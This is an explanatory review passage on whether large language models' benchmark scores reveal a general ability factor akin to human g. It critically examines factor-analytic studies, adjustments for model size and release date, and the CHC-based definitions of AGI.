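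Another weakness, which the second analysis can't remove, is that the results depend heavily on a few unusual models. In the factor scores Burnell and colleagues published, two versions of the largest InstructGPT model (GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions) scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, while the next best model scored 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the reasoning factor is largely a contrast between them and all the other models. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and accounts for more than half of the variance.

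The study's best evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer requests. Models with this training tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). This makes sense because the training rewards useful answers instead of accurate prediction of ordinary text. A single ability behind all 27 tasks would not easily explain why the same training goes with better results on some and worse on others. Without the smallest InstructGPT model, the negative correlation is still about −0.4.

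Finding three factors does not rule out a general factor above them. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and the last two correlated 0.22 with each other. By the formula used to find vocabulary's loading in the four-test example, the square of comprehension's loading on a general factor is 0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22, or almost exactly 1, so the general factor would be nearly identical to comprehension. These figures are very uncertain because, with 29 models, the true value of the 0.22 correlation could easily be zero.

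### One strong factor among 591 models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample, the scores of 3,862 models downloaded in March 2024 from the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Gignac, a psychologist, had earlier argued against mutualism as an explanation of *g* in people.

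Most of the researchers' work on the sample went into removing near-copies. A clustering program grouped models with almost identical scores, which reduced the number to 2,680. Of these, 264 had disappeared from the site within three months and one was a duplicate, leaving 2,415. Finally, the researchers treated two models as too similar if they were the same size and had similar names, which left 591. Names are a crude guide to how different two models are, but the results were much the same with 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models.

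Ilić and Gignac assembled 12 tests from the leaderboard's benchmarks. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical tests of people. In their final model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% they give for *g* in people. The test with the highest loading, 0.96, combined algebra, statistics and econometrics. They called the factor "artificial general ability", leaving open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

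### The failed model with four human abilities

Ilić and Gignac had planned to look for narrower abilities as well as a general factor. Before the analysis, they assigned each test to one of four abilities from the CHC model: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. A general factor would account for what the four abilities share, as it does in people.

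The analysis did not produce a valid solution. For two of the four abilities, the variance not explained by the general factor was negative, which is impossible.

The correlations suggest where the plan went wrong. Consider HellaSwag, one of the three tests assigned to fluid reasoning. It describes an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away, and asks which of four sentences is the most plausible continuation. These are some of its correlations with other tests:

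| Test | Ability it was meant to measure | Correlation with HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary quantitative reasoning | Fluid reasoning | 0.45 |
| School mathematics word problems | Fluid reasoning | 0.58 |
| Winogrande | Reading and writing | 0.95 |
| Passages on US history | Reading and writing | 0.82 |
| Law, ethics and philosophy | Subject knowledge | 0.85 |
| Algebra, statistics and econometrics | Quantitative knowledge | 0.61 |

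HellaSwag ranks models almost exactly as Winogrande does. In a typical Winogrande item, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the model must choose whether the garage or the backyard is small. Both tests require a model to understand a short description and know how everyday situations work. Neither has much in common with arithmetic, so it isn't surprising that HellaSwag correlates much less with the two mathematical tests, even though all three were supposed to measure the same ability.

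Spearman's correction from 1904 shows what this does to the whole model. The three fluid reasoning tests correlate with one another at only 0.55 on average, well below the average for all 12 tests. They correlate with the subject knowledge tests at 0.74, and the subject knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98. The estimated correlation between the two abilities is therefore

0.74 / √(0.55 × 0.98) = 1.01

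The same calculation for fluid reasoning and reading gives 1.00. An ability that correlates perfectly with others cannot be statistically distinguished from them, and an estimate even slightly above 1 makes its residual variance negative.

The failure is good evidence against this sorting of the tests, but weaker evidence about whether models have a separate ability for fluid reasoning, because none of the 12 tests measured that ability well. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this and note that they had no matrix puzzles. Researchers also disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Burnell had classified HellaSwag as a test of knowledge, but in his data it loaded on comprehension.

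The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, one assigned to fluid reasoning and the other to quantitative knowledge. Correcting for their measured reliabilities raises it only to 0.44. If questions from the same test correlate this weakly, a label such as "quantitative reasoning" explains little about how models differ.

After the planned model failed, Ilić and Gignac looked for one that would fit. A single factor wasn't enough. Two factors fitted only slightly better, and correlated with each other at 0.78. The model they settled on has a general factor behind all 12 tests and a weaker factor behind the reading and knowledge tests. It also allows three pairs of tests, including HellaSwag and Winogrande, to correlate more than these factors explain. Its CFI of 0.984 indicates a good fit, but this is weaker evidence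 because they adjusted the model to the same data they used to judge it. Their two larger samples can't independently check the result, because all three samples come from the same 2,415 language models.

### Why the factor is stronger than *g*

Ilić and Gignac offer several reasons why models' scores should correlate more strongly than people's. One is that models' scores are more reliable, because the tests had a median of 300 questions and a model does not get tired or lose concentration. The median reliability was 0.97, compared with 0.88 in the manual of a standard Wechsler test and probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice.

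Spearman's correction for unreliability gives a rough estimate of this effect. If human tests have a reliability of about 0.78, an observed correlation of 0.47 corresponds to a true one of 0.60. For the models, the correction only raises the correlation from 0.73 to 0.75. Reliability could therefore explain around half of the gap between humans and models. Ilić and Gignac tested this differently, using only their six shortest tests, which had at most 52 questions each. The average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

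The other reason is that the tests were too similar. All were verbal or mathematical, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. A narrower battery tends to produce a stronger general factor. The fair comparison is with the verbal parts of a Wechsler test, which correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

Ilić and Gignac note that this is still below 0.73, but their comparison adjusts only for the similarity of the tests, not for their reliability. If the verbal parts have a reliability of about 0.78, their true correlations are 0.71 to 0.77, a range that includes the models' 0.75. With the manual's reliability of 0.88, the true correlations would be 0.63 to 0.68, and some of the gap would remain. Models' abilities may therefore be no more closely related than people's are on comparable tests, and the 65.6% does not show that machine ability is more general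 than human ability.

### Ten harder benchmarks

The models on the 2024 leaderboard were mostly small, and its benchmarks have since become too easy for the best systems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten newer benchmarks. The newer tests are harder and more varied than the leaderboard's 12, and cover graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions, and operating a computer by typing commands.

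A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, had the highest loading (0.94), and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, had the lowest (0.77). By the product rule, loadings like these imply an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks, close to the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found.

The researchers chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which guards against mistaking noise for a factor by keeping only dimensions larger than those in random data of the same size. A one-factor result does not show that one factor explains all the correlations. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis also favoured one factor, even though a one-factor model fitted badly.

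The paper's authors concluded that current benchmarks mostly measure the same thing. They therefore gave ten models, all from 2025, three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions in people:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Raven-style matrices | Work out the missing cell, from pictures or from strings of characters |
| Spatial working memory | Search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that cannot contain one |
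| Wisconsin card sorting | Sort cards by an unstated rule, and notice when the rule changes |

The models' average results on these tests correlated 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. The tests look very different from the benchmarks, so this suggests that the general factor extends beyond the benchmarks used to extract it. But with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

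The picture matrices were an exception, with scores that correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Qwen3-VL, an open model from China, solved 49% of the picture problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 28% and two of xAI's Grok models did slightly worse than chance. People average 81%. Matrices are close to the centre of the positive manifold in people, but the picture matrices seem to have been almost outside it in these ten models, probably because scores depended mostly on a model's visual perception.

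With so few models, though, the data are compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.68. Also, the picture problems came from RAVEN, the dataset whose answer options can reveal the correct choice.

Scores on the picture matrices did correlate at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzles that Chollet and colleagues designed, and the paper takes this as a sign of a separate factor for abstract visual reasoning. There is too little data to establish a factor, because only six models had taken both tests and one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored well above the other five on each.

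Models and people had different difficulties on the memory test. The researchers showed the models a full record of their earlier moves. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with one, so their main difficulty was remembering which boxes they had opened. Several models did very badly on the picture version even with the record. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on the hard picture version and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text.

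The researchers also compared which versions of the memory and card tests were hardest for people and for models. The order of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as well as people's orders matched one another. For the other eight models, the order bore little relation to people's or tended towards the reverse. Total scores would not show this, because two test takers can get the same total while finding different things difficult.

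### Epoch AI and a single scale

The research group Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks across a wider range of models and dates. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models on two benchmarks, not their scores. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

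Only the difference of 0.11 supports claims about separate abilities. A model's coding rank already gives a good idea of its mathematics rank. The figures are rough because some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. A wide range of release dates can also raise the correlations.

This agreement justifies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. Averaging each model's benchmark scores would not give a fair comparison, because hardly any two models have taken the same set of tests and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their data contained only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

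The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. For example, a model with a capability of 1.5 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.5, its expected score is 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%.

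Researchers know only the scores, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. This allows comparisons between models that took different sets of tests. Suppose an old model took an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model took the medium benchmark and a hard one. The medium benchmark shows how far apart the two models are, and the other scores help place the easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale.

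The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It likens the index to an IQ test, but the scores are not normed on any sample of people or models, so 130 does not mean two standard deviations above average, as it would on most IQ tests.

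Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do. They assumed a single ability for simplicity, so the fact that they could build an index is not evidence that only one exists. How well the index predicts individual scores is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation.

The errors vary systematically by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on a software-repair benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Developers evidently produce models with different strengths, which cannot be represented by a single number.

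The index also predicts a model's time horizon, which was not part of the data used to build it. The time horizon, measured by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This supports the index's validity, although index scores and time horizons have both risen over the years and would correlate to some extent for that reason alone.

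*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out another problem, which arises when people are added to the scale because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models. Such a benchmark would need a low difficulty for people and a high one for models, but the formula gives each benchmark only one difficulty. The proposed extension therefore uses four skills instead of one capability.

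### Why the number of factors differs

Burnell and colleagues found three factors and the 2026 study of 156 models found one, while other results fall in between:

| Analysis | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | A general factor and a weaker one for reading and knowledge |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor |

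The choice of tests is part of the explanation. Four of the 27 tasks in the 2023 study measured how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text, and these make up most of the language modelling factor. The later studies included no tasks of this kind, so they could not have found such a factor even if it still existed. Similarly, giving people only verbal tests could not reveal a spatial factor.

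The models changed as well, and an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, cannot appear as a factor. The ADeLe Team, which proposes rating models on 18 abilities defined in advance, attributes the conflicting results mainly to changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. The 2023 data support this view. Reasoning stood out as a factor when two models were far better at it than the rest. Once most new models could reason to some degree, and the better reasoners were also better at other things, reasoning tasks would mostly have contributed to the general factor.

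The 2023 sample also mixed models with and without instruction tuning, and this difference separated reasoning from language modelling. A sample made up only of instruction-tuned models lacks that contrast.

Finally, researchers describe the same correlations differently. Burnell and colleagues let three factors correlate and did not add a general factor. Ilić and Gignac included a general factor in their final model from the start, so whatever the tests had in common was attributed to that factor first. Their intermediate model had two factors correlating at 0.78, and if it had fitted better, they could have reported two related abilities instead.

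It can be difficult to decide how many factors to keep, even within one dataset. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one component explains almost 70% of the variance, which the researchers describe as consistent with a *g* factor. But parallel analysis allowed up to three components, and the researchers used three for their predictions.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar borderline case. In the data behind the index, the first principal component captured about half of the variance, with positive weights on all the benchmarks that mattered most. A second component barely exceeded the level expected from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. This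 small component is more credible because it matches the errors in the index's predictions and Anthropic's known emphasis on coding. The analysis filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

The ADeLe Team further object that it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying abilities while also calling them jagged, meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. But factors describe differences between models, and their number is not a count of the abilities inside each one. Suppose that every model is much better at writing code than at reading clocks, and that newer models improve on both. Each model would have a jagged profile, yet a single factor could describe all the differences between them.

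## Whether the machine factor reflects ability, size or release date

When Spearman compared schoolboys' examination places, he adjusted them for age, because an older boy had an advantage in every subject. Language models' scores need a similar adjustment for size and release date. Models differ greatly in size, and one released in 2026 usually beats one from 2023 on almost every benchmark. Differences in either size or date could make scores correlate across benchmarks even if models of the same size and date showed no general factor.

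The product rule gives the amount that a background variable of this kind can explain. Suppose that size correlates 0.6 with one benchmark and 0.5 with another. If the benchmarks have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If they actually correlate at 0.70, something else is at work, and the correlation among models of the same size is

(0.70 − 0.30) / √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.58

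Adjusting for age, model size or release date can remove too much. An older boy really does know more Latin, and developers build larger models because they expect them to be more able. If size produces ability, removing everything related to size also removes some of the ability. Adjusted correlations can therefore show that a factor reflects more than size or release date, but they can't show that the part removed was unrelated to ability.

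### Parameter count

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Developers choose this size, whereas psychologists have no comparable design variable for people. Neural scaling laws describe how next-word prediction improves smoothly as developers increase parameters, training data and computation together in the right proportions.

In a sample of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor. Scores on the factor rise steeply with size up to about 10 billion parameters and slowly after that, so the rank correlation is higher, at 0.62. The 12 tests have an average loading of 0.81 on the factor, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between size and a typical test. By the formula above, holding size constant would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to roughly 0.64.

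Kearns makes a much stronger claim, that the general factor in such studies is best explained as "a proxy for model scale". He used 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard, with sizes from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Their scores came from 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64.

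He then fitted an S-shaped curve to each task, predicting a model's score from its size, and correlated the variation in scores that the curves left unexplained. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first dimension of the data shrank by a fifth.

These figures are evidence against the strong version of his claim. For size alone to produce correlations of 0.64 between tasks, it would have to correlate about 0.8 with every task, which means explaining 64% of the variance in each. It explained at most 52%, on a task about humorous misspellings of names, and only 12% on puzzles about who is telling the truth. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it doesn't include how much text a model learned from, and a better measure might explain more.

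### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's main argument rests on a new statistical model. His structured capabilities model is a factor analysis with an added equation for each capability:

capability = *w* × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Because of the logarithm, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters counts as much as going from 50 to 100 billion. Each capability has its own *w*, so size can matter more for some capabilities than for others.

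He also wanted scores to follow an S-shaped curve, rising from the level of guessing and flattening near 100%. His software could not fit such curves, so he transformed each score to log((score − *c*) / (1 − score)), where *c* is the score expected from guessing. On a task with four options, 60% becomes −0.13, 90% becomes 1.87 and 95% becomes 2.64. The transformation widens differences near the top, where a few percentage points can separate very different models.

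Kearns compared versions with and without each change, always with five factors. These are the shares of common variance for the largest factors in three of them:

| Scores | Size included | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

He concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is illusory. But the factor had already split up when he transformed the scores, before he added size to the model, and adding size changed almost nothing. Its disappearance is therefore not evidence that it reflected size.

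The positive manifold also remained. The transformation keeps the models in the same order on every task, so the rank correlations still average 0.64. Kearns let his five factors correlate, as Burnell and colleagues did with their three, and a general factor above them could account for those correlations.

The evidence from model fit is mixed. With transformed scores, the version without size reproduced the correlations slightly better (CFI 0.984 versus 0.978). The version with size did better on two indices that favour versions under which the data are more probable and penalise complexity. A language model's size therefore helps to predict its scores, but this would also be true if size produced a real general ability.

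Kearns also tested how well his statistical model predicts language models' scores. He left out one task at a time and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of language models to work out how those capabilities related to the missing task, then predicted the top 20%'s scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for ordinary principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

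His model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and a single task accounts for 70% of it. The comparison with size is more informative, because the principal components predicted better than size on all 19 tasks, even though they contain no information about size except what can be inferred from the scores. If they were only a proxy for parameter count, they should have done no better than parameter count itself.

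### Release date

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so studies of these models usually adjust for release date. Epoch AI illustrates why date matters with METR's time horizon measurements, which cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Two benchmarks that cover those years will therefore rank most pairs of models the same way, even if they rank models released in the same month differently.

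Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate this effect from the rest. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the table was empty. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core tests:

| Test | Content |
|---|---|
| MMLU | General and academic knowledge |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems |
| MATH | Competition mathematics |
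| HumanEval | Writing short programs |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science |

The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to the scores on each test, predicting a model's score from its release date, and analysed how far each score fell above or below the line. A model now counted as good at mathematics only if it scored higher than its release date predicted.

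Release date explained from 47% of the variance in scores (on GSM8K) to 72% (on GPQA Diamond). Date alone would make those two tests correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58, the product of their correlations with date. Before the adjustment for date, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance across the five tests, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87. After it, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

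*One Capability or Many?*, a larger study, reaches a similar but less certain conclusion. It uses a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard on which the company Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself. The study covers 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor's scores. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

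This drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The share is also unstable. It rose to 90.2% when the analysis kept one configuration per model, which removed only seven of the 96, and to 94.5% with rank correlations instead of ordinary ones. Both changes are bigger than the effect of date. A safer conclusion is that one factor still stood out from random noise after the adjustment.

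Training computation was known for 58 configurations. Adjusting these for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by 9.3. The paper suggests that date and computation overlap because later models also use more computation. Overlap would explain why adding computation makes little difference, but not why it makes the reduction smaller. With 58 configurations and such an unstable measure, the difference between the two reductions may not be meaningful.

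Both studies assume that progress follows a straight line. If scores rose in jumps or accelerated, some of the effect of date would remain in the adjusted figures and make the general factor look stronger than it is. But date is a proxy for the better data, better algorithms and additional computation behind newer models, so the adjustment also removes real progress.

### Whether the factor has weakened

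Comparing only models from the same period is another way to limit the effect of date. Krakauer divided his sample into four periods and used the four tests that cover the most models:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
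| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He concludes that the general factor rose and then fell. In his account, companies at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, so every ability improved together. Then they began to specialise, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 appeared.

The samples are far too small to establish this. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% for the last period is close to what chance would give. Krakauer acknowledges that the apparent second factor in that period is only descriptive.

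His better evidence is the fall between the two middle periods, from 92% to 77% with all five tests. But for a single pair of tests, a correlation of 0.90 across eight models and one of 0.73 across seven differ by less than one standard error. Averaging over several pairs helps little, because all the pairs come from the same few models.

Krakauer also argues that release date cannot explain the fall, because there is almost no time trend within a six-month period. The later period lasted six months, but the earlier one lasted thirteen. He estimates that scores on MATH rose by 34 percentage points a year. General progress therefore had more than twice as long to raise the correlations in the earlier period.

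Ceilings on the tests could also have lowered the correlations. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models get nearly everything right, the remaining differences are small and depend more on luck, which lowers correlations even if ability is as general as before.

He also found that adding one model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the weights that define the first component by 6.4 degrees, which he interprets as a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. But the old and new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions, so the component barely changed.

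Specialisation could plausibly weaken the general factor. To show that it does, researchers would need many more models per period, periods of equal length and tests hard enough for the newest models.

### Negative correlations after removing the factor

Krakauer reports another sign of specialisation after removing the first component from the five core tests. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as "suppression", meaning that the general factor hides trade-offs in which improving at one thing makes a model worse at another.

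The negative average follows from the arithmetic. The five tests had nearly equal weights on the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46. Removing a component with equal weights is the same as subtracting each model's average from its five standardised scores. The remainders add up to zero for every model, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on at least one other.

If the leftovers always add up to zero, the variance of their sum is zero too. Suppose that each leftover has variance *v* and that two of them have an average covariance of *k*. The sum of five has five variances and twenty covariances, which gives

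5*v* + 20*k* = 0, so *k* / *v* = −1/4

The average correlation therefore has to be close to −0.25, whatever the models are like. The four-test example at the start was built with one general factor and no trade-offs, yet removing its first component makes all six correlations negative. Their average is about −1/3, as it must be with four tests.

Individual correlations can still be informative if they are far from −0.25. The leftover correlation was +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. This suggests two groups of tests, one for hard reasoning and one for routine step-by-step work. Krakauer's check against random data did not confirm a second component, but it could hardly have done so, because the second component needed to exceed 1.48 and the last four components together made up only about 0.5 of the total of 5.

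The date-adjusted scores show the same two groups. They correlate at 0.86 within the reasoning pair, 0.90 within the routine pair and 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. But all three correlations are positive, so the scores show no trade-off. Models that did better than expected for their date on GSM8K's school mathematics also tended to do better than expected on GPQA Diamond's graduate science.

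### Near-copies and shared data

Size and release date vary among distinct models, but some samples also contain many versions of the same model, which can create a correlation between benchmarks even when distinct models show none. If 20 models have uncorrelated scores on two benchmarks, adding 20 copies of a model that is two standard deviations above average on both raises the correlation from 0 to 0.67. Copies of an average model would leave it at 0, and copies of a model two standard deviations above average on one benchmark and two below on the other would lower it to −0.67.

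Near-copies therefore inflate a general factor only if they cluster among models that are good or bad at everything. Their effect on the correlations may be modest, since thinning out similar models hardly changed Ilić and Gignac's results. Kearns did not remove near-copies, so his 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

Krakauer suggests that language models' scores could correlate because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. But shared data can have this effect only if some models have been trained on more of it than others.

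Contamination could make scores on two benchmarks correlate even if the abilities they measure are unrelated. Suppose that scores on each benchmark would have a standard deviation of 10 points without contamination, but half of the models have trained on web data containing leaked questions from both, which raises their scores by 10 points on each. The leak adds 25 to the variance of 100 on each benchmark and creates a covariance of 25, so the scores correlate at 25 / 125 = 0.20. If the leak raised scores by 20 points instead, the correlation would be 0.50.

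Some evidence suggests that contamination has little effect on overall rankings. *One Capability or Many?* cites an analysis in which dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998). That analysis could not account for unflagged contamination.

Unequal preparation can also lower correlations between benchmarks. If one company trains heavily on one mathematics benchmark and a competitor on another, the two benchmarks will rank their models differently. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested this by giving every model the same brief training on a benchmark's questions before scoring the model. The rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, then agreed much better. So some apparent specialisation may only be familiarity with a particular test, and correcting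 for it would strengthen the general factor.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Companies also decide which abilities to work on, and these decisions alone could produce a general factor. Epoch AI describes two possibilities in the essay that found a "Claudiness" component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Developers pay for each improvement separately because customers want models that can do many things.

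Some AI systems look like examples of each. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they outperformed specialised systems on a range of language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look nearly the same whether or not models have a general ability. Suppose that mathematics and computer use are entirely separate abilities, and that three companies have budgets of 10, 5 and 1 units for each. The first company's model will be best at both and the third company's worst at both, so the scores correlate perfectly. A general factor summarizes these scores accurately, but it measures the companies' budgets. No general ability is involved, as in Thomson's experiment with dice. If budgets grow every year, the factor will also track release date, as it does in practice.

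Claude models scored highest and OpenAI's lowest on Epoch AI's second component, which Epoch treats as slight evidence for the contingent world. If one underlying ability controlled everything, Anthropic's work on programming should also have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it did not.

This is weak evidence, as the essay acknowledges. A deep world could also contain such a component, because Spearman's theory always allowed for specific skills alongside the general factor. An intermediate case is also possible, in which work on one ability helps the others a little, as in mutualism.

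Developers' spending is similarly ambiguous. They invest heavily in practice environments for particular industries, which makes sense if each skill needs its own training, but would also make sense in a deep world if practice in one industry improved a model's performance in many others.

Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a benchmark of an unusual ability follow the general factor. If the factor exists only because companies pay to improve many abilities at once, the scores should not follow it, because no company would have paid to improve the unusual one. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't tell which abilities are unusual for a model. The choice of benchmarks is also biased, since new ones attract more attention if the best models do badly on them. Training a model on one skill and then measuring the others would be a more direct test than analyzing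 existing scores.

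## Whether fluid, crystallised, eductive and reproductive apply to machines

Even if language models have a general ability, it need not divide into the same parts as human ability. Psychologists separated fluid from crystallised intelligence partly because the two change differently with age and after brain damage. Models don't age, and their knowledge and abilities all come from training. The terms might still be useful for sorting tasks, but calling a matrix puzzle "fluid" when a machine solves it assumes the machine hadn't already learned how to solve such puzzles.

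### Intelligence and artificial achievement

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, make novelty part of the definition of intelligence. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes. Artificial intelligence is the same capacity in an artificial system that uses computational algorithms. Measuring either requires a standardised task with agreed right answers and test takers who have had no exposure to it. Ideally, the test takers shouldn't know what type of question to expect.

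Achievement is what people gain through instruction or practice in a particular field, and extensive practice can turn it into expertise. One college student could repeat 106 digits after about 600 hours of practice, while a typical adult manages about seven. Such gains tend to be narrow. In another study, people who trained with digits got no better at remembering letters.

Gignac and Szodorai think current AI systems are more like this student than like someone facing a new problem. Developers often train models on the kind of content the tests contain, so a high score may show only "artificial achievement".

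Gignac and Szodorai's definition suits matrix puzzles better than vocabulary. To illustrate proper scoring, they use a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "ambiguous", which mostly tests whether someone has seen the word before. Taken literally, their novelty rule excludes this question and much of crystallised intelligence, even though the CHC model they recommend includes both.

They could reply that people rarely study for a vocabulary test. They do say that one well-known achievement battery is really an IQ test, because people may not have had specific training on its content. But if "novel" only rules out deliberate preparation, much of what language models learn from text also qualifies, such as the word "ambiguous" picked up from ordinary web pages. A rule strict enough to exclude that learning would also exclude human vocabulary.

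Detterman's 2011 challenge to computer scientists had two levels. At the first, programmers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, the computer had to use what it already had, and only success at this level would count as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may have met the second condition to some extent, because developers know that they shouldn't train on benchmarks. However, developers' knowledge of this rule is weak evidence that they follow it. Ilić and Gignac also say that models often generalise poorly and make errors that even people of low ability would avoid.

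### Matching a well-educated adult

AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to research on human tests, as Krakauer observes. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are an exception, and McGrew is one of the authors. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. They derive ten abilities from the CHC model and give each a maximum of ten points:

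| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete a Raven's matrix | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
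| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |
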